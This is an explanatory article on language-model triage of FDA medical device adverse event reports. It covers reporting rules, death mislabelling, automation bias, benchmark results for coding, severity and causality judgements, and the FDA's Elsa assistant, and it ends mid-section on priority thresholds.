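# Automation bias in language-model triage of medical device adverse event reports

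## How device reports are filed, labelled and read

A medical device adverse event report is a report to a regulator or manufacturer that a device may have caused or contributed to a death, an injury or a malfunction. The devices range from bandages to ventilators. In the United States, the reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives more than two million a year and uses them to look for products that are hurting people. Nobody can give that many reports equal attention, so regulators and manufacturers need to triage them, or sort them by urgency. This sorting determines which reports a person reads first, later or never.

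Language models can now do much of this work, including labelling reports, ranking them and summarising each in a couple of lines. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A reviewer who sees a report labelled "routine" may read it less carefully or skip it. Working without the models also carries a risk, because reports that nobody has time to open can't help protect patients.

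### From the bedside to the regulator

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, stops working. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital must report the event to the pump's manufacturer. If the patient dies, the hospital must also report it to the FDA. Importers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, and must also report malfunctions to the manufacturer, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. Distributors only have to keep records. Hospitals may file on paper, but manufacturers and importers must file electronically under the rules in the FDA's *eMDR*. Nurses, patients and relatives can also report directly to the FDA but are not legally required to.

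Manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) explains that they have 30 days to do so, or five working days for certain high-risk events. The article covers a study in *The BMJ* of manufacturers' initial reports between September 2019 and December 2022. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, manufacturers filed 71.0% of these reports on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Better triage cannot shorten these delays because it starts only after a manufacturer files a report.

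### What a report contains

The reporter first has to choose an event type. *Death* applies when the device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, or when the clinical cause of death is unknown. *Injury* covers events that threaten life, permanently impair the body, or require treatment to prevent such impairment. *Malfunction* means the device failed to meet its performance specifications. These are the definitions in *Device-related patient outcomes for coronary stents*, a study based on the same FDA data.

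The event type records what happened to the patient, not how dangerous the fault is. A pump that stops could lead to a report of any of the three types, depending on what was in the bag and how soon a nurse came by. During the period the *BMJ* study covered, manufacturers filed 2,866,693 malfunction reports, 1,552,268 injury reports and 13,587 death reports. Death reports made up about 0.3% of the total, or some 4,000 a year.

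The narrative follows in two free-text fields. One describes the event, and the other holds the manufacturer's comments and any evaluation of the device. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details before it publishes the text. When a manufacturer sends a follow-up report, the FDA adds the new information to the old, so the decisive sentence may be at the end of a long entry and may appear months after the first version.

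The third part is a set of codes from a vocabulary that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) maintains so that authorities in different countries can describe the same failure in the same words. Some codes describe what went wrong with the device, and others describe what happened to the patient. The FDA's lists for 2025 contain 885 device problem codes and 1,144 patient problem codes. The obvious code for the pump is "Pumping Stopped", which appeared 28,872 times in reports from late April to late August 2026, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. The most frequent code in those months, with 172,790 uses, was "Failure to Osseointegrate", which means that bone did not fuse with an implant.

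Codes make reports countable but lose a good deal of information. Broad terms overlap with narrow ones ("Battery Problem" and "Premature Discharge of Battery", or "Break", "Fracture" and "Mechanical Problem"), so two careful people could easily code the same report differently. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models assign these codes, notes that nobody has formally measured how consistent the coding is. It adds that some of the codes originally come from manufacturers, who may have an interest in which code is chosen.

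The codes are also compulsory, but they can be uninformative. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements* lists changes for 2022 and 2024 that make the electronic system reject reports without them. A manufacturer can still comply by choosing "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem", the fourth most common device code in the openFDA count, with 72,988 uses. Sometimes that choice is honest, because the device was discarded or the investigation has only begun.

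The problem is worst in summary reports, where one filing stands for several events. The FDA formally ended its main programme for these in 2019 but still allows some through exemptions. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a *BMJ* study of such filings. About 57% carried the code for no identified problem, and 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. In addition, 11% wrongly gave the number of events as one, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. Anyone who sorts reports by code, with or without a language model, has to work from these entries.

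### What a reviewer can do with it

The Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), the part of the FDA that regulates medical devices, is mainly responsible for the reports. A single report rarely proves anything. The FDA warns that reports contain errors, that many events go unreported, and that a report does not establish that the device was at fault. But a reviewer who notices that something looks wrong can start a process that may end with the device coming off the market.

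The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). In 2022 CDRH had received reports that a silicone endotracheal tube, which carries air into a patient's windpipe, was not ventilating properly. CDRH wrote to health care providers about its evaluation of the reports. Two days later the manufacturer sent its customers a safety notice, and in September the FDA put the recall in Class I, the category for recalls of devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

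Inspections can also reveal device problems. In 2023, FDA investigators visiting the maker of a warming blanket learned that the blanket had overheated and burned people. The company had never reported this, so no reviewer could have caught the case from the database. The FDA issued a warning letter, and a recall followed.

The FDA has had to order a device recall only four times since it gained the power in 1990, and never since 1992. Of the 3,934 recalls that GAO counted in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 3,788 and the FDA in 145. GAO does not say how many of the manufacturers' discoveries began with an adverse event report. Still, the proportions are a reason to care about how companies sort incoming complaints as well as what happens at the FDA.

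### How many reports, and in which database

The number of reports has grown fast. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists 99,770 device records for 2005, 862,910 for 2015 and 2,888,001 for 2025. A report that involves two devices produces two device records, so these figures are somewhat higher than the number of reports. The 2025 figure is about 11,500 records per working day. By late July 2026, the FDA had added 1.4 million reports for 2026.

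Since 1999 the public has been able to search device reports in MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, whose search page covers the last ten years. The FDA is now phasing out MAUDE. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform to replace seven databases that together took in about six million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. The agency expects AEMS to be cheaper to run. Drugs and vaccines moved first, and the FDA promised that devices would follow by the end of May.

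The switch of device reports to AEMS, planned for May, did not happen on time. The FDA's schedule lists only tests for device reports on 11 May and 8 June, and sets the actual switch for 27 July, after an outage of almost five days. There is no clear public confirmation that the switch took place then. In September the schedule page still listed it as an upcoming change, and in late November the FDA still wrote that it "is implementing" AEMS. Data kept flowing in the meantime, since openFDA included device reports received as late as 27 August.

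The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* that AEMS does not change reporting duties. It expects outsiders to gain more than those who file reports, with device reports going back to 1986 and built-in charts. The FDA lists AI tools for redaction and for digitising documents among the system's features. Neither tool performs triage, but a platform that holds every report in one format would make automated triage easier to add.

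### Europe, and medicines

European authorities use the same vocabulary for device failures. IMDRF problem codes are compulsory in reports of serious incidents there, according to Casus Consulting (2026), a regulatory consultancy. But the number of reports can differ greatly. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites figures from Germany's device regulator, which recorded 184 deaths linked to device incidents from 2005 to 2015. That is about 17 a year, while the United States records thousands. The paper attributes the low German count to under-reporting, unclear definitions and the lenient rules in force before the current EU regulation. Safer devices presumably do not explain the whole gap. A system for sorting reports that works well on American data could therefore meet a quite different mix in Europe.

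Drug reports belong to an older and more uniform system. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they reach the market, has its own dictionary of medical terms, MedDRA, and an international standard for the electronic format of each case. The FDA has required the newest version of that standard for electronic filings since October 2026. Companies expedite some drug reports and file others with a periodic safety report, so some triage happens before the regulator sees them.

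A drug reviewer mostly has to judge whether a substance caused a reaction. Besides judging whether the device harmed the patient, a device reviewer also has to work out whether a part broke, an alarm failed to sound, the software froze or someone set the device up incorrectly. Much of the research on machine assistance in safety reporting comes from medicines, and it is least likely to cover what went wrong with a device.

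### Labels steered attention before language models did

The event type is itself a triage label, chosen by a person. Its track record shows what can go wrong when readers use a label to decide which narratives to spend time on.

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, looked for reports that described a patient's death in the narrative but were not labelled as deaths. They used an algorithm to search MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient died" or "patient expired". The search returned 290,141 reports. Reporters had labelled 151,145 of these (52.1%) as deaths. The other 138,996 were labelled injury, malfunction or other, or had no label.

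Because a report can contain a matching phrase even if the patient did not die, the researchers read reports by hand, including a random sample of 1,000 without the death label. They concluded that the patient had died in 23% of the matching reports without that label (95% confidence interval 20% to 25%). Applying that rate to all such reports gives about 31,552 deaths filed under another label.

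The same study also yields a figure of 17%, and people often confuse the two. The numerator is identical and the denominator changes:

- 31,552 out of the 138,996 matching reports *without* the death label is about 23%.
- 31,552 out of all 182,697 deaths (the 151,145 with the right label plus the 31,552 without it) is about 17%.

The relevant figure for triage is 17% (confidence interval 16% to 19%), the share of deaths a reader would miss by opening only reports labelled as deaths. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, quotes it correctly. The Becker's Hospital Review headline *23% of medical device deaths not labeled as deaths* gets it wrong, and the German mortality paper repeats the mistake by stating that nearly a quarter of device-related deaths were in the wrong category.

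The number of true errors among the 31,552 reports is harder to determine. Lalani and colleagues counted narratives in which a patient died, whatever the cause. The FDA holds that a report mentioning a death should not carry the death label unless the reporter believes that the device was, or may have been, a factor. For example, a report about a faulty hearing aid should not carry the label if the patient died of cancer, and some of the 31,552 must be similar cases. However, Lalani and colleagues point out that the FDA requires the death label when the cause of death is unknown, so fewer of the reports can have been labelled correctly.

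Labels can also overstate a device's role in an event. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined a set of reports on AI-based devices in which only two carried the death label. Both concerned the same blood glucose monitor, and according to both narratives, the death was unrelated to it.

According to MedTech Dive, the search software used in the 2021 study came from Device Events, whose chief executive, Madris Kinard, is a co-author. The company has a commercial interest in showing that the database needs better searching. The study's hand-read sample gives some protection against bias from that interest.

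The wrong label would matter little if somebody read every report anyway, but accounts differ on whether the FDA does. According to Lalani and colleagues, deaths are the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report. The FDA says in its description of MAUDE that it "reviews all MDRs received" (medical device reports), and FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million reports a year.

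Both accounts could be true, because "review" can mean anything from a software check on the codes to an analyst reading the whole narrative. At five minutes each, three million reports would take 250,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 140 people. The 4,000 or so death reports a year would take 340 hours. It would be natural for an understaffed agency to read the death reports carefully and give the others a lighter check. When the 2021 study came out, the trade outlet MassDevice published a comment that the FDA had not added analysts and that the existing ones might not get through all the lower-priority reports. More recently, officials told GAO that a lack of staff limits their oversight of recalls.

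A language model can therefore be fairly compared only with this system, in which a hurried or self-interested reporter picks one of a few labels, and the label strongly affects who reads the narrative. A model that processed every narrative could plausibly find many of the 31,552, since a simple phrase search followed by hand-checking was enough to estimate their number.

### Automation bias in a report queue

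A model adds a second label, which carries authority because the model appears to have processed the whole text. Automation bias can then lead a reviewer to make two kinds of mistake.

An *omission error* occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the pump example, the manufacturer has filed the event as a malfunction, most of the narrative is about a battery, and the model ranks the report as routine. The last line of the narrative mentions that the night nurse found the patient without a pulse. The reviewer has time to read the report, but sees the ranking, skims the first paragraph and closes it without reaching that line.

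A *commission error* is acting on a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Suppose the model proposes the code "Use of Incorrect Control/Treatment Settings" for a pump report, which puts the blame on the hospital. The pump's event log, included in the manufacturer's comments, shows that the settings were correct and the motor stopped. The reviewer reads the log but assumes the model found other evidence, and confirms the code. The event is then counted as a user error and left out of the tally of pumps that stopped.

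In both cases the reviewer had the evidence in front of them. That separates automation bias from overload, where a report goes unread because the reviewer ran out of time. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both appear in the database as a serious report that nobody followed up.

In a passage on ethics, Agarwal and colleagues list automation bias first among the risks of using such models on device reports. They fear that over-reliance on the models' output would weaken human oversight, with "possible reductions in expert staff under cost-saving arguments". They also worry that models would miss rare but severe events and that reporters might learn to phrase their reports to suit the software. They advise against using their dataset or methods for real regulatory work.

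Agarwal and colleagues give this as a warning, not a finding. They compared models' codes with the codes already in the FDA's data, but did not watch anyone review a report with a model's label on the screen or collect figures on staffing. In the same passage, they say automation is attractive because it could speed up the sorting of a very large number of reports and bring faster follow-up on defective devices.

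The warning contains two claims that need different evidence. The psychological claim is that reviewers who see a model's label will examine the report less carefully themselves, which experiments can test. The budgetary claim is that an organisation that has bought the model will decide it needs fewer experts. This could happen even if every remaining reviewer stayed fully alert, and each would then have more reports to review and less time to question the labels.

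## What language models do with a report, and where they err

Less attentive reviewers and smaller staffs would do little damage if a model's labels were almost always right. How often the labels are right depends on the task. A model could assign problem codes to the infusion pump report, grade the patient's injury, judge whether the pump caused it, or summarise the event in two lines. It can do one of these tasks well and another badly on the same report. They become part of triage only when somebody uses the output to decide which reports to open.

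### Assigning problem codes

To code a report, the model receives the narrative, often with the event type and some device details, and returns one or more codes from the IMDRF vocabulary. A typical error is a code that is too broad or from a neighbouring branch, such as a battery code for a pump whose motor failed.

MADE, the benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues built from the FDA's device reports, tests this task on a large scale. They started with reports from 2015 to mid-2025 and removed those that repeated an earlier event description, which left 5.5 million. An algorithm then grouped similar narratives and picked representatives of each group. They kept every report labelled as a death and a high proportion of those with rarer codes, for a final dataset of 488,273 reports. An ordinary day's intake contains many near-identical reports, so it would probably be easier to code than this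 dataset.

The benchmark has 1,154 possible labels, which cover device problems and patient problems. The codes form a three-level hierarchy, and a report labeled with a specific code is also labeled with the broader codes above it. Reports have 8.79 labels on average, including these broader codes.

Agarwal and colleagues split the data by date. They used 298,825 reports from 2015 to 2023 for training, 71,271 from the first half of 2024 for tuning, and 118,177 from July 2024 to June 2025 for testing. To limit costs, they scored every model on a representative sample of 10,288 test reports. Splitting by date resembles real use, where a model trained on old reports has to code new ones. It also lowers the risk that a commercial model's training data included the test reports.

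The researchers compared more than 20 models, which they set up in two main ways:

- *Fine-tuning* adjusts a model's internal weights using reports that already have codes. In the version that scored best, the model outputs a probability for each of the 1,154 labels and assigns those that pass a threshold.
- *Prompting* leaves the weights alone. The prompt contains instructions, the list of labels and ten similar reports from the training data with their codes, and the model writes out its answer.

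### What a macro F1 of 0.54 means

The main score is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all labels. Each label's F1 combines *precision*, the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the reports with that label that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

Macro F1 gives a rare code the same weight as a common one, which is useful if the rare failure is the one that kills people. Suppose 100 pump reports should carry the code "Pumping Stopped", and four should carry a rare code for a pump that delivers a whole bag at once. The model assigns the common code to 100 reports and is right 90 times, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. It assigns the rare code to four reports and is right once, for an F1 of 0.25. The macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores,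 0.575, although 91 of the model's 104 assignments (87.5%) are correct.

Two models tied for the best overall score on MADE, 0.54. One was a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5, a much more general model, which was only prompted.

| Share of training reports with the label | Number of labels | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | GPT-5, prompted |
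|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 144 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 481 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 348 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Less than 0.01% | 181 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| All labels | 1,154 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

A score of 0.54 does not mean that the model codes 54% of reports correctly. Agarwal and colleagues also measured label overlap (the number of labels found in both the model's output and the reference, divided by the number found in either), which was 0.62 for Llama and 0.57 for GPT-5.

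Both models do worse on rare labels, but Llama's score falls much further. Labels in the rarest group had fewer than about 30 training examples each, and GPT-5 could presumably make up for some of that shortage with general knowledge of medicine and engineering. The other reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were also relatively strong on rare labels, though their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

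The scores for the rarest labels are imprecise. A label that occurs in fewer than one report in 10,000 would turn up about once in a test set of 10,288, so a single hit or miss decides its score. The average over 181 such labels is more reliable than the score for any one label.

How the user sets up a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.08 when prompted. An organisation could therefore get very different results from two products built on nearly the same model. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its score of 0.54 is a baseline for newer models rather than a limit on what they can do.

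### When the reference code is wrong

MADE treats the codes in the FDA's data as the correct answers, although some come from manufacturers and nobody has measured how consistent the coding is. Each report also appears to have had only one coder.

Suppose the manufacturer of the pump with the intact event log entered "Use of Incorrect Control/Treatment Settings", but the log shows that the motor stopped. A model loses points for returning "Pumping Stopped" and gains them for repeating the manufacturer's choice. Fine-tuning could make the problem worse, because the model learns from thousands of such choices.

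A high score on MADE would therefore show that a model can predict what a coder entered, which is useful for tasks such as suggesting codes for reports that lack them. It would not show that the model can catch a coder's mistakes, which is a large part of the purpose of a second review. When careful people would code the same report differently, even an excellent model will sometimes appear to fail. To distinguish the model's errors from problems with the existing codes, experts would have to code a sample of reports without seeing those codes, then compare both the model's codes and the database's with their own.

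In *A Framework for LLM-Guided and ISO 5338-Aligned Data Engineering*, Muaz, Janjua and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper solution, keeping only reports on which a language model agreed with the code in MAUDE. They started with 10,000 random reports from 2016 to 2025 and removed duplicates, reports without codes and reports with uninformative codes such as "Insufficient Information", which left 2,899. Google's Gemini Flash 3 then coded these from the narrative alone, with a list of 1,522 codes in the prompt.

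Apart from differences at the most detailed level, Gemini and MAUDE agreed on the device problem in 1,728 reports and on the patient problem in 1,224. They disagreed on 40% of the device problems and 58% of the patient problems, which is a lot given that the least informative reports had already been removed.

The researchers next gave the agreed reports to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without any worked examples. They counted a report as correct if at least one of the model's codes matched at least one reference code. For device problems the model was right 59.5% of the time at the broadest level, 52.3% at the middle level and 36.1% at the most detailed. For patient problems the figures were 68.8%, 55.5% and 23.0%. (The study's abstract presents 23.0% as the figure for device problems, but the results table has it under patient problems.)

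The model often found the right family of codes but chose the wrong code within it. This would matter less to a reviewer who wants a rough sorting of pump failures than to one who counts a specific defect over time. GPT-OSS-120B also scored well below GPT-5 on MADE, reaching only 0.40 even with ten examples in the prompt.

### Rare events and unusual wording

Agarwal and colleagues fear that models may miss rare but severe events and reports "written in unconventional ways". Their benchmark can test only part of this, because it leaves out labels with fewer than five examples and every code added to the vocabulary after December 2023. A new kind of device failure for which regulators created a code after that date therefore cannot appear in the test as a category of its own, although finding such failures is one of the main reasons to collect reports.

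Some rare codes describe trivial faults, and a common code such as "Pumping Stopped" can belong to a report of a death, so a code's rarity does not show how dangerous the event was. The drop from 0.74 to 0.12 is good evidence that a fine-tuned model handles unfamiliar categories badly. But MADE's labels do not record urgency, so nobody can use them to calculate the share of urgent reports that the model would miss.

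Cautious wording in the reports causes a separate difficulty. According to Muaz and colleagues, the regulatory staff who write most manufacturers' reports often use phrases such as "the device may have contributed to" to protect the company from liability. They think this explains most of the mismatches between Gemini and MAUDE, with human coding errors behind a smaller share. The explanation is plausible, but they did not have experts read the discarded reports, so some of the mismatches could be Gemini's mistakes.

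The test omits the less clear reports. GPT-OSS-120B would probably do worse on these, which are the ones a hurried reviewer would most want help with.

Language models should handle paraphrase better than the older tools. A search for "patient died" would not find a narrative in which the nurse found the patient without a pulse. A language model has a good chance of connecting the two if it receives the whole text. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned their models with a limit of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. The average report has about 370, but a long entry with several follow-ups would exceed the limit, which could cut off a decisive last line.

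### Judging severity

To assess severity, the model uses the narrative to grade the harm to the patient. It can grade the harm too low because the crucial fact appears late or is stated only indirectly, or because the model relies on the event type the reporter picked.

Sohoni, Sohoni and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Classification of Adverse Events After Hydrogel Perirectal Spacer Insertion*, tested language models on reports about SpaceOAR, a gel that doctors inject between the prostate and the rectum to protect the rectum from radiation. They read 97 MAUDE reports by hand and recorded the problem, any change to the timing of the radiation, and the severity on a standard scale. They then compared three families of models with the human reading. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best overall score among the models, 4.96, compared with 4.99 for the human reviewers.

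The researchers then ran GPT-4o on all 1,455 SpaceOAR reports from 2015 to 2024. The most common main problem was gel in the wrong place (58.7%), followed by infection, inflammation or abscess (10.4%), fistula (an abnormal passage between organs, 7.1%), and rectal ulcer (4.7%). GPT-4o found intensive care in 0.1% of the reports and death in 0.3%.

This result is much better than any on MADE, and it came from an older model. The task was also much easier, since it involved one device that can go wrong in a limited number of ways. The result is encouraging for a manufacturer with a single product, or a clinician who wants to know what has happened with one implant, because people tend to put off reading 1,455 reports by hand.

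However, 97 reports are too few to assess how GPT-4o handles the worst outcomes. If 0.3% of reports involve a death, a sample of that size would contain fewer than one such report on average, so the comparison gives almost no information on whether GPT-4o recognises deaths. The overall score also combines several kinds of judgement, so it does not show whether an error was a missed death or the wrong name for an ulcer.

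Research on hospital records offers some evidence of how well language models detect serious events. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviews 83 studies, mostly on medicines. In one, a system built on open models searched hospital notes for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs) that patients had developed during their stay. Depending on the test, it found between 87.5% and 100% of the cases, so at worst it missed one in eight. It correctly cleared 94.9% to 98.9% of the patients without an embolism. However, the system was searching for one specified event, whereas a device reviewer has to look for events of any kind.

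Even a perfect severity grade doesn't fully capture urgency, because it describes harm that has already happened. A pump that stops while a nurse is standing next to it may hurt nobody, but the same fault could kill the next patient. A model that grades only the injury will give the report a low priority.

### Judging cause

To judge cause, a model needs the sequence of events, the patient's other illnesses and treatments, and what is known about the product. It returns a category such as "probable" or "unlikely". The recent studies with detailed error counts concern medicines, and they show a common weakness in the middle categories, where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

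*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 55 cases from the FDA's drug reports. Most patients had taken several drugs, so the cases required 337 separate judgements about whether a drug had caused an adverse event. Three experts assigned each drug to a category, mainly "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely", and the majority view became the reference. The researchers then ran four models five times on every judgement, with six styles of prompt.

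The best configuration used Gemini 2.5 Flash and matched the experts in 80.4% of judgements. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.64. GPT-5.4 was the newest full-size model in the study, but with its best prompt it reached only 68.6% and a kappa of about 0.5.

Gemini did well at the extremes. It matched the experts on 90.5% of the "unlikely" judgements and 92% of the "certain" ones, though only five drugs were in the "certain" category. It matched them on only 27.7% of the "possible" judgements. Over the five runs, Gemini made 195 assessments of drugs that the experts considered possible causes, rating 54 as possible, 62 as probable and 79 as unlikely.

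Ha and colleagues suggest that models could do a first round of triage, with experts carefully reviewing the cases that a model labels "possible". In their own data, however, this rule would send experts only the 54 of 195 assessments that Gemini labelled "possible". The 62 that it overrated would still get attention as probable causes. The remaining 79, or 41%, would be classed as unlikely, so nobody would have a special reason to check them.

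People find these cases hard as well. In a first pilot, the three experts disagreed too much to meet the study's standard, and they had to discuss how to interpret the categories before trying again. In the main study, their agreement was 0.76 on a similar scale. A different panel may therefore have given the same answer as Gemini in some of the "possible" cases counted as its errors.

The study also left out one of the harder parts of the job. The researchers gave the models dates, doses and outcomes in an orderly format, without free narratives. They accepted only cases that had complete start and end dates for every drug and met some other requirements. Of 6,228 reports in which a reaction had come back after the patient took the drug again, only 30 qualified. A tool in daily use would mostly have to work with reports that don't meet these requirements.

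*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among four AI agents. One searches the medical literature, one checks the drug's label, one determines whether a doctor can observe or measure the reaction, and one weighs the clinical evidence. The system follows the Naranjo scale, a list of ten questions whose total score gives a verdict of doubtful, possible, probable or definite. The researchers tested it on 215 reports containing 1,562 drug-reaction pairs.

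MARCA's final verdict matched the experts' for 79.4% of pairs (kappa 0.59). Most of the disagreement was again at the lower boundary, between doubtful and possible. MARCA rated 195 (28%) of the 685 pairs that the experts called possible as doubtful, and 100 of the 867 that they called doubtful as possible. The hardest question was whether something other than the drug could explain the reaction. MARCA attributed the reaction to something else more readily than the experts did, giving a lower score in 205 pairs and a higher one in only 23. As Lopez and colleagues point out, these differences don't prove that the experts were right.

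The headline figure probably makes the agents look better than they are, for three reasons. A junior assessor read the agents' evidence and assigned the points, so the process was not fully automatic. The same assessor had also scored the cases for the expert reference, which a senior colleague then reviewed. A single report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs, so it had a large influence on the result.

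A high percentage of agreement can also be misleading. MARCA and the experts agreed on 100% of pairs for five of the Naranjo questions because the reports lacked the necessary information and every pair scored zero. A system that always answered zero would have done equally well on those questions. The same could happen with device reports if nearly all of them are routine and a model calls everything routine.

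Both studies found that models underrate some borderline cases. In studies of drug interactions, however, Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude frequently reported interactions that were not in the reference list. Such errors create extra work, whereas an underrated report may not be followed up at all. An organisation can't tell which type of error a model will make without testing the model on its own reports.

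These results should be applied to devices with care, because the evidence is different. Drug assessors can ask whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they restarted it, but a failed hip implant is not put back in to see whether it fails again. Device reviewers instead have evidence such as event logs and examinations of returned parts, and neither study tested a model on evidence of that kind. The difficulty with alternative explanations does seem likely to carry over. The problem described in a pump report may be due to the battery, the nurse or the patient's heart disease, and choosing between them takes the sort of reasoning on which MARCA's answers most often differed from the experts'.

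### Summarising

A summary turns a long narrative into a few lines or a completed form. The model can leave out something important or add something that is not in the report. A summary of the pump report might correctly mention a depleted battery and a returned device but omit that the patient had no pulse.

*Analysis Model for Infant Incubator Adverse Events Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reports on infant incubators in China. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight model, on material that included 2,530 texts about incubator incidents from the country's non-public reporting system. The tool extracts the main elements of an event, analyses what happened, and looks up relevant regulations so that the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. Under Chinese guidelines, a report should cover elements such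 as the time and place, the injury, the malfunction, its cause and the measures staff took.

The tool recovered 81.5% of the elements. Its analysis of the events was accurate in 89.8% of cases, and its answers to questions about regulations were accurate in 93.8%. These are good figures for a small model that a regulator could run on its own computers. However, the 81.5% figure counts all elements equally, even though missing the injury could change what a reviewer does next and missing the incubator's location is only a nuisance.

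Xia and colleagues also used GPT-4 to clean, standardise and expand the training texts. They argue that some untidiness in real reports is helpful because it stops a model from relying on superficial patterns. It is unclear how much of that untidiness remained after the cleaning, and the amount affects how well the tool would handle a nurse's improvised description.

Invented content is harder to notice than a gap in a form. Kim and colleagues' review describes drug names, mechanisms and causal claims that models made up, and warns that they can be coherent and clinically plausible. The review found models generally more dependable at extracting specific facts than at open-ended reasoning. One study of drug-label summaries found them readable and informative, but concluded that someone had to check them for missing safety information. In another study, a drug company's safety department saved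 significant time by drafting case letters with ChatGPT.

Most of the 83 studies used past data or benchmarks, and few tested a tool in daily work. Two reviewers, working independently, judged the evaluation design to have a high risk of bias in 58 and 63 of the studies. Both the good and the bad results therefore deserve some caution.

### What the FDA's own tools do

In June 2025 the FDA gave all its staff access to Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model. According to the FDA's announcement, Elsa can summarise adverse events to support assessments of a product's safety. The agency was also using it to identify high-priority targets for inspection, but the announcement does not mention using it to rank reports.

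*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, from the beginning, some employees called the tool accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers. Three of the current and former employees CNN later interviewed said Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One said staff could not rely on any answer they didn't have time to check. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem.

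These complaints were about research literature, so they do not establish how often Elsa gets an adverse event report wrong. Such errors may be less frequent, because the model is given the report and does not have to recall a study. The complaints may also be out of date. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini.

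On 6 May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data. Staff previously had to upload documents to Elsa themselves, but the FDA has begun to connect the two systems so that staff can query the data directly. The agency says that human experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output. At a conference the next day, an FDA official said that HALO keeps the data segmented by center (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*).

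It is unclear whether HALO includes device reports. As an example of what the system might allow, Athni describes a reviewer who is assessing a new implant and uses HALO to search earlier applications, clinical evidence and MAUDE all at once. The FDA's announcement doesn't mention MAUDE. *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes HALO and AEMS, the new system for adverse event reports, as separate platforms.

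If staff start to query adverse event data through Elsa, the model could also make errors when translating their plain-English questions into database queries. A faulty query can return a believable but wrong number. In one study that Kim and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 wrote correct queries for a drug safety database only 8.3% of the time, rising to 78.3% when it was given a document that explained the organisation's data.

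Neither of the FDA's announcements mentions CDRH-GPT, a separate assistant for the device center, so they don't show whether that tool handles adverse event reports. The agency's plans may also change. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

Elsa's documented use on adverse events is summarising. An employee who asks for a summary has already chosen the reports, whereas a triage system would select which reports the employee reads. Elsa 4.0 lets staff build custom agents and workflows, which could make a report-sorting tool fairly easy to set up, but the FDA has not described one in either announcement.

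## How a priority score decides which reports a person reads

A triage model gives each report a score, such as the estimated probability that an expert would send it for follow-up. The organisation that runs the model sets a threshold. Reports that score above it go into a flagged pile for people to read, and the rest go into an unflagged pile. The same scores can produce a short or long flagged pile, depending on the threshold.

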